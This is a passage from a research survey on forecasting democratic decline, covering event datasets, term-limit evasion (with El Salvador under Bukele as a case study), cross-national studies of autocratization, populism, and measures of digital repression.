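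The hardest problem for forecasting is that event records leave out non-events. Coders record the month in which a president packs a court, for example, but not the months in which a president could have done so and did not. A modeller has to list every country and month, enter a zero wherever no event is recorded, and then decide which zeros are real and which are gaps in the coding.

### Counting news stories instead

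*Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries with a High-Quality Corpus* (Moratz, Springman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Machine Learning for Peace project at the University of Pennsylvania collected more than 120 million articles and used software rather than students to identify the main event and country in each. The resulting dataset covers 20 kinds of event by month in 65 developing countries from 2012 to 2024. More than 95% of the articles come from domestic outlets, which report many events that the international press ignores.

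| | DEED | Machine Learning for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Case studies and Freedom House reports | News articles |
| Coding | By hand | By software |
| What is measured | Individual events | Share of news coverage |
| Countries | 152 or 156, including rich democracies | 65 developing countries |
| Latest year | 2023 | 2024 |

The University of Pennsylvania's *Civic Space Data Dashboard* shows the share of a country's articles each month that concern a given type of event. If 30 of 2,000 articles concern legal changes, the value is 1.5%. Every month has a value, which solves the problem of missing zeros, and using a share corrects for some countries having more news than others.

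However, the measure depends on a free press. Machine Learning for Peace's *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption* (2025) notes that journalists are unlikely to be willing or able to report on corruption where press freedom is low. The same presumably applies to court-packing. A leader who captures the media could therefore make the series fall just as the country becomes less democratic, and a model might count this as an improvement. According to Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space Data & Forecasts*, the team partly corrected for this by giving more weight to independent outlets in seven countries, including India and the Philippines. The same page warns that a coding change sharply lowered the values for eleven categories, including purges and legal changes, so earlier forecasts were no longer comparable with the data.

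A third record, International IDEA's Democracy Tracker, is more useful for live forecasts because it is still updated. Staff at International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, write monthly reports on events in each country and rate their impact from "exceptionally negative" to "exceptionally positive" (*Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide*, 2026). The ratings distinguish a minor court reform from the dismissal of a whole court, whereas a simple count of events would treat them as equal.

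### Turning events into inputs for a model

DEED averages only about six events per country per year, spread over 76 categories. A monthly count of attacks on the courts would be zero almost all the time, so a quarterly or yearly count is more practical. Another option is a running total in which each event gradually loses weight:

$$x_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} e_{t-k}\, 2^{-k/12}$$

Here $e_{t-k}$ is the number of events $k$ months before month $t$. An event counts as 1 in the month it happens, 0.5 a year later and 0.25 after two years. If a government packs a court in May and the court abolishes a term limit in September, the September total is about 1.8.

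The modeller then has to adjust for coverage. Suppose that over five years DEED has 60 events for one country, 6 of them attacks on the courts, and 15 events for another, 3 of them such attacks. The first country has twice as many attacks, but they make up 10% of its events, compared with 20% in the second. Neither the count nor the share is clearly the right measure, so it makes sense to try both and see whether the forecasts change.

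A fair test on past data also has to allow for publication delays. DEED may date an event to May 2021, but a Freedom House report covering 2021 would not have come out until 2022. DEED is updated too slowly for live forecasts, since the version released in December 2025 stops at 2023.

There is little evidence on whether such inputs predict a later decline in democracy. Moratz and colleagues report that their monthly data help identify and forecast major political events. The university's DevLab combined the data with economic indicators to forecast civic space (people's freedom to organize, speak and influence politics) up to six months ahead. But the outcomes it forecast came from the same news data, so accurate forecasts would not show that court-packing or media repression predicts a fall in V-Dem's scores. The forecasts stopped after November 2024 because the Trump administration cut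 the funding, according to DevLab's *Forecasts*.

A more useful test would compare a model of onset that uses only V-Dem's past scores with one that also uses event counts. V-Dem's experts know about most of the same events, so the counts are valuable only if they add information that the scores lack. They are most likely to do so between elections, when V-Dem's election indicators do not change. *Elections as Windows of Opportunity* (2024), a working paper from the Machine Learning for Peace project, found that backsliding is more pronounced in those periods.

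### How often presidents try to outstay their limits

Term limits make non-events countable, because every president who reaches the limit and leaves on time is a case without evasion. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) identifies 234 occasions in 106 countries, between 2000 and August 2018, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. It then uses news reports and academic studies to determine what each president did beforehand.

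They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, or 26% of the 234. They write "about one-third" in their summary, which does not match these counts. Six of the 60 were meant to benefit a past or future president, which leaves 54 for the sitting president, or 23% of the 234.

| Main route | How it works | Attempts | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Abolish the limit, add a term or lengthen terms | 40 | 15 |
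| New constitution | Claim that terms under the old one no longer count | 5 | 0 |
| Court reinterpretation | Get judges to rule that the limit does not apply | 6 | 1 |
| Proxy successor | Install an ally and keep control | 6 | 4 |
| Delayed election | Stay on because no vote has taken place | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 60 | 20 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution, and 46 of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections.

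All 16 attempts to abolish the term limit by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add one more term failed. These failure rates do not show which route a president should choose, because stronger presidents have better options. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents ask for a single extra term when they doubt they have the support to abolish the limit.

Courts stopped only one attempt to evade term limits, when Colombia's Constitutional Court prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. They helped the leader in 30% of the successful attempts. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that popular resistance is a better defense, since it defeated most of the failed amendments. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament buildings.

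This conclusion partly depends on how Versteeg and colleagues counted attempts. When a president never made a formal proposal, they counted an attempt only if there were both concrete steps and social unrest, such as major protests or a campaign of intimidation. Zambia's Frederick Chiluba qualified because his supporters harassed opponents before he dropped a planned amendment. A president who quietly sounded out his party, met resistance and gave up would not qualify. The data therefore probably understate how often a leader's own allies stop an attempt, though Versteeg and colleagues say only a few cases required this kind of judgment.

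### Attempts since 2018

By June 2024, leaders of 14 African countries had stayed beyond two terms after evading limits, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024). Its list includes evasions by the presidents of Egypt (2019), Côte d'Ivoire (2020) and the Central African Republic (2023), all after the period Versteeg and colleagues covered. Over the same period, the presidents of Mauritania and Nigeria left office on time.

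The Africa Center lists Salva Kiir of South Sudan four times between 2015 and 2022. Yet *Holding the Line*, from the US democracy-promotion organization NDI, names South Sudan as one of only two African countries with executive presidents that never adopted a term limit. A forecaster who listed only presidents with a constitutional limit would leave Kiir out.

Togo adopted a parliamentary constitution in 2024, and in May 2025 President Faure Gnassingbé moved to a new and more powerful office, president of the council of ministers, which has no term limit. This route fits none of the five categories well. In October 2025 Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire won a fourth term. He had evaded the term limit in 2020 by arguing that the 2016 constitution restarted the count, which also kept him eligible in 2025.

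### A list of leaders at risk

Forecasters can use a much higher base rate once a president reaches the last permitted term. Zhu's data imply that the annual risk of an attempt to overstay in a presidential democracy is 1.6%. For presidents in their last permitted term, the data of Versteeg and colleagues imply a risk of about 23% over the whole term (95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 29%). The two figures use different definitions, but most of the gap arises because the second covers only leaders who have a reason to act.

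About 12 presidents a year reached their limits between 2000 and 2018. At 23%, a list of 12 would contain two or three who try to stay. To rank them, a forecaster can look up facts that are mostly public:

- how many votes an amendment needs, and how many the president's party has
- whether voters also have to approve it in a referendum
- who appoints the constitutional court, and when its judges' terms end
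- whether the president has already evaded a limit.

In the United States, for example, Donald Trump's last permitted term ends in January 2029. Leaders most often evade term limits by amending the constitution, but that would be very difficult for him because three-quarters of the states would have to approve an amendment allowing a third term.

Forecasters should start watching long before a leader's term ends. Cameroon abolished its presidential term limit in 2008, three years before Paul Biya's term was due to end, and China did so five years before Xi Jinping's was due to end. Waiting for the leader to announce a plan is risky. Paul Kagame of Rwanda did not say whether he wanted another term until an amendment allowing it had passed.

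The list has two large gaps. Prime ministers rarely face term limits, so Viktor Orbán would never have appeared on it. A president who abolishes the limit no longer has a term-limit date to track, so the list also loses the most entrenched leaders.

### When evasion comes too late as a warning

An attempt to evade a term limit is most useful as a warning when the president still needs other people's consent, because the outcome is uncertain and the attempt shows what he wants before he has the power to get it. In Colombia, Uribe won the right to a second term, tried for a third, and left office when the court ruled against him. The country remained a democracy, so a forecaster who treated his first success as proof of a coming breakdown would have been wrong.

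In established autocracies, evading term limits mainly confirms that the leader already faced few checks. When China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, 2,958 of 2,964 legislators voted in favor, which shows that the legislature had stopped checking the leader long before.

In many cases between these extremes, the leader first captures the institution that is supposed to enforce the term limit and then evades the limit. In Honduras, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber in December 2012. In 2015 the reconstituted chamber allowed presidents to seek re-election. The dismissals were a better warning than the ruling because they came more than two years earlier.

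### El Salvador, 2019 to 2026

El Salvador followed the same sequence more quickly. Nayib Bukele took office in June 2019 under a constitution that barred presidents from immediate re-election, so it was clear from his first day that he was due to leave office in June 2024.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Bukele enters the legislature with armed soldiers to press for a security loan |
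| February 2021 | His party, Nuevas Ideas, wins two-thirds of the seats |
| May 1, 2021 | On its first day, the new legislature replaces all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber and the attorney general |
| September 3, 2021 | The new judges rule that a president may serve two consecutive terms |
| March 2022 | The legislature approves a state of emergency after a surge in gang killings |
| February 2024 | Bukele wins re-election by a landslide |
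| January 2025 | The legislature ratifies a rule that lets a single legislature amend the constitution, instead of two in succession |
| July 31, 2025 | The legislature allows indefinite re-election, lengthens terms from five years to six, abolishes the runoff and brings the next election forward from 2029 to 2027 |

The most informative step for a forecaster was the replacement of the judges in May 2021, four months before the ruling. Bukele then had three years left in his term and had not said he would run again, but the only court that could interpret the limit now consisted of his party's appointees. A forecaster starting from the 23% base rate should have raised the estimate to well above 50%.

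Forecasters could learn much less about Bukele's intentions from the July 2025 amendment, since he was already serving a term that the constitution had prohibited when he first took office. The January change to the amendment procedure was an earlier sign. It did not mention re-election, but it removed the need to wait for another legislature, and six months later Bukele's allies used it to abolish the term limit in a single day. Changes to amendment procedures are rare, public and easy to date, so they are good candidates for an event record.

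V-Dem later dated the start of El Salvador's decline to 2018, so these events came late as a warning of wider decline. But no one could have known that date at the time. Someone tracking events could have reacted when soldiers entered the legislature in February 2020, more than a year before V-Dem published its scores for 2020 and the judges lost their posts.

Bukele is now seeking a third term under the new rules. Nuevas Ideas confirmed him in July 2026 as its candidate for a six-year term, and he was the only contender (Gestión, *“Dictador cool” Bukele buscará tercer mandato en El Salvador sin rivales a la vista*, 2026). In August, Colón and Ramazzini found only two opposition candidates, whose parties were together expected to win less than 3% of the vote (*Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition*, 2026). Bukele registered with the electoral tribunal in November (Diario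 Co Latino, *Bukele busca quedarse en el poder hasta 2033*, 2026), and the election is on February 28, 2027. If he wins, his term will end in 2033, and the constitution will allow him to run again.

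## Studies of which democracies start to autocratize

Records of events and term limits are most useful once a particular leader is already a concern. To estimate the risk earlier, researchers compare many countries and look for conditions, such as poverty or weak courts, that tend to precede democratic decline. Some of their results conflict, often because the studies explain different outcomes. For example, a country can be quite likely to start declining but still very unlikely to become an autocracy.

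### Coups and takeovers

Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, used a model to test whether democracies reach an age at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. He distinguished military coups from takeovers by elected leaders. In a summary of the results, *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), he counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were coups, 27 were takeovers, and eight happened during civil wars or popular uprisings.

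Democracies become safer from coups as they age. The annual risk is about 1 in 33 for a new democracy and falls to 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. If each rate held constant for twenty years, the chance of a coup in that period would be 46% at the first rate and 10% at the second. Svolik found no such drop in the risk of incumbent takeovers. With only 27 cases, he could easily have missed a modest drop, but one as large as the drop for coups would have been harder to miss.

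Both coups and takeovers are more common in poor and stagnating economies, so a democracy's wealth distinguishes them less clearly than its age does. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, while takeovers are more likely in new democracies that have a presidential constitution or are rich in natural resources, such as Venezuela and Russia.

The share of democratic breakdowns attributed to takeovers by sitting leaders, rather than to coups, depends on the data. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) puts it at 49% using Polity scores, which go back to the early 1800s, and 76% using Freedom House ratings, which start in 1972. He classifies each case by its first step. He counts Panama in 1951 as a takeover, for example, because the president dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution before the army removed him. He also finds that takeovers are now the most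 common way for democracies to end mainly because coups have become rare, and that the rate of takeovers is not historically unusual.

### Starting to decline and breaking down

Svolik's cases are all completed breakdowns. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used V-Dem's autocratization episodes to study separately whether a democracy starts to decline and whether it survives the decline. Between 1900 and 2019, democracies started to decline in 96 of the 4,374 country-years in which they could have, a rate of 2.2% a year.

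Of those 96 declines, 59 began after 1992, or about two a year, compared with one every two and a half years before. The rate rose partly because there were many more democracies after 1992. The two periods contain similar numbers of democratic country-years, so the annual risk for a single democracy rose only from about 1.7% to 2.7%.

For the first stage, Boese and colleagues used a regression that predicts whether a decline begins in a given year. For the second, they used a model that accounts for declining democracies not being a random sample of all democracies. They measured most conditions a year earlier.

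| Condition | Avoiding the start of a decline | Avoiding breakdown after a decline has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that constrain the executive | More likely | More likely |
| Long experience of democracy | More likely | More likely |
| Higher income per person | More likely | No clear difference |
| More democratic neighbours | No clear difference | More likely |
| A legislature that constrains the executive | No clear difference | No clear difference |
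| A military coup | Less likely | Less likely |

The result for courts is the most relevant to power grabs by leaders, and Boese and colleagues call courts the "last bulwark" against breakdown. But cause is hard to tell from effect, because once a leader has begun dismantling a democracy, weak courts may only reflect how far the leader has got. In Hungary, Orbán's party took control of the Constitutional Court within three years, but democracy broke down only after eight, so measuring the courts one year earlier does not solve this problem.

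These results also cover every kind of democratic decline, including those caused by soldiers and wars. A condition that protects only against coups could therefore appear to protect against power grabs by elected leaders.

### Inequality, polarization and parties

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) covers only declines driven by elected leaders. Its list of cases, adapted from Laebens's, has 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. The main measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). Each extra point is associated with about 7% higher odds that a country's democracy is eroding.

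That outcome is awkward for forecasters because it counts each period of erosion once for every year it lasts, or about nine times on average. The model therefore estimates the chance that a country is eroding in a given year, rather than the chance that erosion begins. If the first probability, $p$, stays fairly stable, the annual risk that erosion begins in a country that isn't already eroding is roughly $p / (9(1-p))$.

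| Country | Gini in 2017 | Chance of eroding in a given year | Implied chance of starting to erode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% | 0.5% |
| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| South Africa | Highest in the sample | 31% | 5% |

Rau and Stokes tested the link between inequality and democratic erosion in more than 100 models. It held with four sources of Gini data, with measures of wealth instead of income, and when they compared each country with its own past. They think erosion is unlikely to cause inequality, and in Bolivia and Ecuador incomes became more equal while democracy eroded.

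There are two reasons for caution. First, the sample includes only countries that stayed democratic from 1995 to 2020 or eroded in that period, and leaves out democracies that fell to coups, so it depends on outcomes that a forecaster in 1995 could not have known. Second, in the model with a time trend, the odds of erosion rise by 20% a year, or sixfold in a decade. Rau and Stokes interpret this as leaders learning from one another, but expert coding that became stricter over time would produce the same trend. Extending the trend to 2030 would give implausibly high risks.

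They found no sign that older democracies are safer, even when they left out the United States. This seems to contradict Boese and colleagues, but Svolik's results suggest an explanation. If age protects mainly against coups, it should matter much more in a sample that includes coups than in one limited to elected leaders. Treisman's results fit this explanation less well, since a longer democratic history went with a lower risk of takeover in two of his three datasets.

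Polarization also predicted erosion in Rau and Stokes's models, which used V-Dem's measure of how hostile supporters of rival parties are to each other. This is probably because voters who fear the other side will forgive their own side's leader for breaking the rules. Chong and Gradstein (2026), in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, used V-Dem data for 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and found that polarization rises before democracies collapse and destabilizes them more than it destabilizes autocracies.

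Treisman doubts that V-Dem's polarization scores can support such findings, because experts who know that a democracy collapsed will tend to remember the preceding years as divided. The scores hardly correlate with two survey-based measures of hostility between parties. The United States in 2020 also scores as more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994. The evidence on inequality is less vulnerable to hindsight because it comes from income statistics, but Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown in his own, much longer sample.

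Another possible predictor is whether the main parties support democracy. According to Poliscidata's *Party Systems Predict Regime Shifts*, Fabio Angiolillo, Felix Wiebrecht and Staffan Lindberg built an index of this support for 178 countries from 1970 to 2019 and found that changes in it often come before changes of regime. The regression tables in the *Appendix to Party Systems, Democratic Positions, and Regime Changes* show that the risk of autocratization is highest when the index is between about 0.25 and 0.45 on its scale from 0 to 1. The risk is lower where nearly all parties support democracy, and also where hardly any do, presumably because those countries have little democracy left to lose.

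The index correlates at 0.89 with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), so it might add little to a model that already includes the EDI. The gap between the two scores is more informative, because autocratization was more likely where parties were less democratic than the institutions they worked in. Forecasters most need to detect such cases, where a country's institutions look healthy but its largest party wants to get rid of them.

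The evidence on attitudes is weaker. Treisman reanalyzed a 2020 study by Claassen, which had found that public support for democracy falls before V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index does. The link held in electoral democracies but disappeared in liberal ones. He also rechecked a study of Latin America that linked democratic breakdowns to the beliefs of political elites. That result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where the key actor was usually a radical army.

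### Does wealth still protect democracies?

The main studies disagree about several of the most familiar predictors. The table shows what each found about the risk.

| Condition | Svolik: takeovers | Boese and colleagues: start of any decline | Rau and Stokes: erosion by leaders | Treisman: takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Lower | Lower | Slightly lower in some models | Lower in two of three datasets |
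| Longer democratic history | No lasting fall | Lower | No effect | Lower in two of three datasets |
| Presidential system | Higher | Not tested directly | Not tested | Unclear |
| Democratic neighbours | Not reported | No effect | Not tested | No effect |

In Treisman's Polity model, doubling income is associated with a risk of takeover about a third lower, and each extra percentage point of economic growth is associated with a 6% lower risk. The estimated risk is 58% higher in presidential systems, but the uncertainty range runs from 10% lower to nearly three times as high. Zhu's figures on attempts to overstay showed a much larger gap between presidential and parliamentary democracies.

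Treisman is the leading defender of the view that rich, old democracies remain very safe. He finds that no democracy has broken down with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years, excluding foreign occupations. The richest to fail was Hungary in 2018, when US income was about $55,000 per person. He puts the annual risk of breakdown in the United States at 0.04% using Polity and 0.07% using V-Dem. By the Polity estimate, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to fail than the United States. The published version of the study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), also concludes that the US risk is extremely low.

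He argues that recent breakdowns were to be expected because so many poor countries with weak states became democracies after the 1970s. To test this, he fitted models to data from before 2000 using only income and state capacity, then compared the number of breakdowns they predicted for 2000 to 2018 with the actual number.

| Source of the democracy data | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
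| Freedom House | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |

Three of the four results are very close. For V-Dem, however, the model predicted fewer than half of the breakdowns, and Treisman had to add economic growth and several measures of democratic history to raise the prediction to 46. As in the dispute between V-Dem and Little and Meng, either V-Dem's experts recorded breakdowns that did not happen or they noticed real ones that the other datasets missed.

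The estimates for the United States are less reliable than the general pattern. No democracy that rich has broken down, so the model has to extrapolate, and its estimates of the annual risk range from 0.6% with Freedom House data to 0.00002% with the Lexical Index. If rich democracies have lasted 1,000 country-years without a breakdown, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3% a year, several times the Polity and V-Dem estimates. Polity's coders stopped classifying the United States as a democracy in 2020, though Treisman argues that this broke their own rules.

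Many of Treisman's critics are concerned with democratic decline, including decline that stops short of autocracy. Kaufman calls the view that development protects democracy "not wrong" but "incomplete", because it covers only countries that became autocracies. He lists 24 democracies that declined seriously, only half of which became electoral autocracies. They include well-established middle-income democracies such as Poland and Brazil, as well as South Korea and the United States. He leaves open whether the United States will remain an exception among the richest countries. According to Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Treisman accepts that the quality of US democracy could plausibly erode. The steep fall in US scores in 2025 does not refute him, because V-Dem still counts the country as a democracy.

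The studies still disagree about what happens after a decline has begun. In Rau and Stokes's model, a country as unequal as the United States has about a 1% chance of starting to erode each year. If Treisman's 0.07% annual chance of breakdown is also right, only about 7% of such declines would end in breakdown, compared with 77% of finished declines in all democracies since 1900. Wealth would then have to protect declining democracies strongly, but Boese and colleagues found no clear sign that it does. The 1% may be too high for a rich country, because it takes account of inequality but not income, or the 0.07% may be too low. Too few rich democracies have started to decline for researchers to settle the question.

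The effect of wealth may also differ between countries. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (2025) presents evidence that political rights improve after economic contractions in poorer countries and after expansions in richer ones. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, reanalyzed V-Dem data for 113 countries. Using a standard linear model, they found no direct effect of income on the level of democracy. Using a more flexible model, they found an effect whose direction changed with the level of development. These opposite effects had roughly canceled out in the linear model.

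### Populist leaders

Country conditions change slowly, so a forecaster also wants to know whether an election result changes the risk. The most obvious such result is the victory of a populist, a leader who claims to speak for a true people whom the elite has ignored. *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), a Tony Blair Institute report by Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk, was an early attempt to measure what such leaders do in office.

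According to the Wilson Center's *Populism and Democracy*, Kyle and Mounk identified 46 populist leaders or parties by consulting 66 academic publications and experts on each country or region. Their article *What Populists Do to Democracies* (2018) reports that 23% of populist governments started democratic backsliding, compared with 6% of other governments. After controlling for income, recent economic performance, democratic history and civil conflict, they found that populist rule was associated with declines of 7% in press freedom, 8% in civil liberties and 13% in political rights.

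Populist governments therefore appear about four times as likely as others to backslide, but this estimate is imprecise. If the 23% backsliding rate covers all 46 cases, it represents about 11 governments, with an uncertainty range of roughly 13% to 37%. Backsliding required a fall of only one point on Polity's 21-point scale, and more than three-quarters of populist governments did not experience even that.

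The list may be biased. A leader who attacks the courts attracts academic attention, and some of the resulting articles will call that leader a populist. A leader who campaigned in similar language but governed normally may never appear in the literature. The label would then partly reflect the damage it is supposed to predict. A forecaster has to decide whether a candidate is a populist before the candidate takes office, so a fair test would use only speeches and party programs from before the election.

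Cole and Schofer (2023) used three independent lists, including an updated version of Kyle's, so that their results would depend less on any one list. They compared each country with itself over time between 1990 and 2017, which removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as a history of military rule. They found that populists often enact the changes their rhetoric suggests. This gives forecasters a reason to take seriously campaign promises to rein in judges or rewrite the constitution.

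Comparing a country with its own past still leaves a selection problem, because populists may win where democracy is already weakening. Suppose a country's democracy score falls by 0.01 a year over ten years, from 0.80 to 0.71, and a populist takes office halfway through but has no effect on the decline. The average score in the populist's five years will still be 0.05 lower than in the five years before. V-Dem's dating suggests that this is a real concern, since the declines in India, El Salvador and Nicaragua began before Modi, Bukele and Ortega took office. To address it, researchers can compare countries that elected a populist with countries that did not but had been declining at the same rate before the election.

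Selection matters less when the goal is only to predict. If populist victories reliably come before declines, they are useful warnings whatever the cause. But if the earlier decline explains the pattern, information about who won will add little to a model that already includes recent democracy scores.

Some political scientists argue that populists usually fail to do lasting damage. A study of Hungary and Venezuela alone cannot show how likely such damage is, because the leader succeeded in both. To dismantle a democracy, a populist needs weak institutions and usually also some unusual source of support, such as a crisis to solve or a windfall to spend. Chávez had oil revenue, while Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro had neither advantage to the same degree and left office after losing an election. Kyle and Mounk's own figures fit this view fairly well.

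Populism is also a poor explanation of the worldwide trend. The Tony Blair Institute's *Divisiveness or Delivery* counted only 12 populist leaders in power after 2023, close to a 20-year low, while V-Dem was reporting dozens of autocratizing countries. The size of a leader's majority may be just as informative as their style. Orbán, Chávez and Bukele all gained enough seats to rewrite the rules with little or no help from the opposition, and a forecaster can look up the seat count the day after the election.

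### Statistical significance and useful forecasts

A condition can be clearly related to the start of a decline but help little in predicting one. Boese and colleagues found a statistically significant link between strong courts and avoiding a decline, but note that the differences in risk are relatively small. Democracies with only moderately strong courts also avoid a decline in nearly every year.

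The problem would exist even if the result were generous: if half of the study's 4,374 country-years had weak courts, and weak courts doubled the risk.

| Courts | Country-years | Declines that began | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,187 | 64 | 2.9% |
| Strong | 2,187 | 32 | 1.5% |

If courts made no difference and each country-year were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance in only about one in a thousand samples. Yet a forecaster who warned about every democracy with weak courts would be wrong 97% of the time and still miss a third of the declines. With today's 87 democracies, the forecaster would issue more than 40 warnings a year for one or two real cases.

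Combining several conditions improves the ranking of countries, but most of these conditions are also poor guides to timing. South Africa has had very high inequality for decades, but Rau and Stokes's data show erosion there only from 2008 to 2016. Their model would have estimated a similar level of risk before, during and after that period. Income has the same drawback. *Economic Development and Democracy*, a review by Treisman, finds that higher income is associated with democratic survival over 10 to 20 years but not necessarily over shorter periods. He suggests that events such as an economic crisis or a change of leader trigger the effect, so a forecast for the next two years also needs to include those events.

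Coppedge and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a variable is worth including. They remove it from the model and check whether forecasts for data the model has not seen get worse. Of 396 possible relationships between their variables, 160 passed this test, and 84 also met a stricter threshold. In their model, civil society, the rule of law and well-organized parties had the strongest direct influence on democracy. But the model predicts a country's level of democracy, which usually changes little from year to year. A variable could therefore pass the test by improving forecasts for stable countries without helping to identify the few that are about to decline.

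## Digital repression data as a predictor

Income and inequality change too slowly to show when a leader will try to seize more power. A government can cut off the internet overnight, so digital repression may give a more timely warning. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) defines it as the use of new technologies, mainly the internet, social media and AI, to repress citizens and keep political control. It includes internet shutdowns, online censorship, surveillance, state disinformation and arrests for online speech.

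In Cambodia, thousands protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and gave itself wide powers over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government also used force against the protesters, so the case does not show how much the online measures contributed to the decline.

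### How researchers measure it

Most studies use the Digital Society Project (DSP), an expert survey with 35 questions about politics online. *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), the latest release, covers 179 countries from 2000 to 2025. Experts score internet shutdowns, for example, from 0 (the government shuts down the internet "extremely often") to 4 ("never, or almost never"). V-Dem then combines their answers using the same statistical model it uses for its democracy scores.

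In the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), experts rate a government's technical capacity to filter websites or shut down the internet "independent of whether it actually does so in practice", and they rate its actual use of these methods in separate questions. A high score means more capacity on the first scale but less repression on the second, so a modeller has to reverse one of them before comparing the two.

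Frantz and colleagues combined six of the questions into an index of use and four into an index of capacity. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2026) uses eight questions on use and the same four on capacity, for 2004 to 2024. One capacity question asks whether the government has the staff and resources to defend against cyber attacks. A well-run democracy should also score high on that question, so high capacity alone is not a sign of danger.

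Researchers can use the count of internet shutdowns kept by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, which draws on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. It includes only shutdowns that took place, so it doesn't measure a government's capacity to impose them.

| Form of repression | Frantz and colleagues | Feldstein | Access Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdowns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
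| Blocked websites and platforms | Yes | Yes | Platforms |
| Censorship of posts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surveillance of social media | Yes | Yes | No |
| State-controlled social media | Yes | No | No |
| Government disinformation | No | Yes | No |
| Arrests for political content | No | Yes | No |

Feldstein's index also includes false information spread by the major political parties. These may be opposition parties, so the index can rise because of what a leader's opponents do.

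*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since Access Now's count began in 2016. About half were in Myanmar (95) and India (65). Raw totals would therefore mostly reflect those two countries, and recording only whether each country had a shutdown in a given year might work better. A model of power grabs by leaders should also exclude the 18 shutdowns imposed by actors abroad. The totals change after publication. The first count for 2024 was 296 (South Asia Times, *Emboldened offenders, endangered communities*, 2025), but it has since risen to 304.

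Network tests are another source that does not depend on expert judgment. Volunteers for OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, test websites from their own connections. According to OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship*, the project's software classifies each site as "blocked", "down" or "OK" and estimates the confidence level of each result. Coverage depends on where people are willing to run the tests.

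Records of spyware and surveillance purchases mainly measure a government's capacity. In a few months, a government can now buy surveillance capabilities that once required an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police had one spy for every 66 citizens, but a government using modern tools needs only a small trained team. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and that Israeli companies had sold spying software to governments including those of Angola, Nicaragua and the United Arab Emirates.

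A dated spyware contract would be an excellent input for a forecast, but buyers and sellers usually keep these deals secret. Even the use of spyware can take years to become public. In Egypt, cyberattacks on dissidents' phones began in 2016 and led to at least 33 arrests, but the reports that Frantz and colleagues cite came out in 2019. A list of known cases would have had no entry for Egypt in the years when a warning was most useful. Missing records are therefore weak evidence that a government has not bought spyware.

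### Does digital repression keep rulers in power?

Frantz and colleagues tested this on dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, when 41 regimes collapsed, or about 3.8% a year. They compared regimes with one another and found that those scoring one unit higher on digital repression (slightly more than one standard deviation) had a risk of collapse 1.3 percentage points lower the next year. That difference is about a third of the average risk, but the result was not statistically significant with two other standard methods.

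The effect was close to zero when the study compared each regime with its own past. The more repressive regimes may therefore have lasted longer for other reasons, such as a strong ruling party. With only 41 collapses, the study could also have missed a modest effect. It measures regime survival, and a regime can outlast its leader, so it provides little evidence on whether digital repression protects the leader personally. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, note that insiders oust most authoritarian leaders, while most research on digital repression is about controlling the public.

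The evidence on protest is stronger. A one-unit increase in digital repression within a dictatorship lowered the chance of a protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Preventing protests may help a leader stay in power, because popular resistance defeated most of the failed attempts to amend term limits that Versteeg and colleagues studied. But most of the leaders who made those attempts had first won power in democratic elections, and nobody has shown that digital repression reduces protest by the same amount in democracies.

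### Does it rise before a decline or only with it?

The closest evidence on timing concerns violence. Frantz and colleagues found that increases in digital repression were associated with increases in torture and political killings. They also ran a Granger test, which showed that past digital repression improved predictions of physical violence beyond what past violence alone could predict. The same test found no such effect in the other direction. This suggests that digital repression comes first, at least in countries that are already dictatorships.

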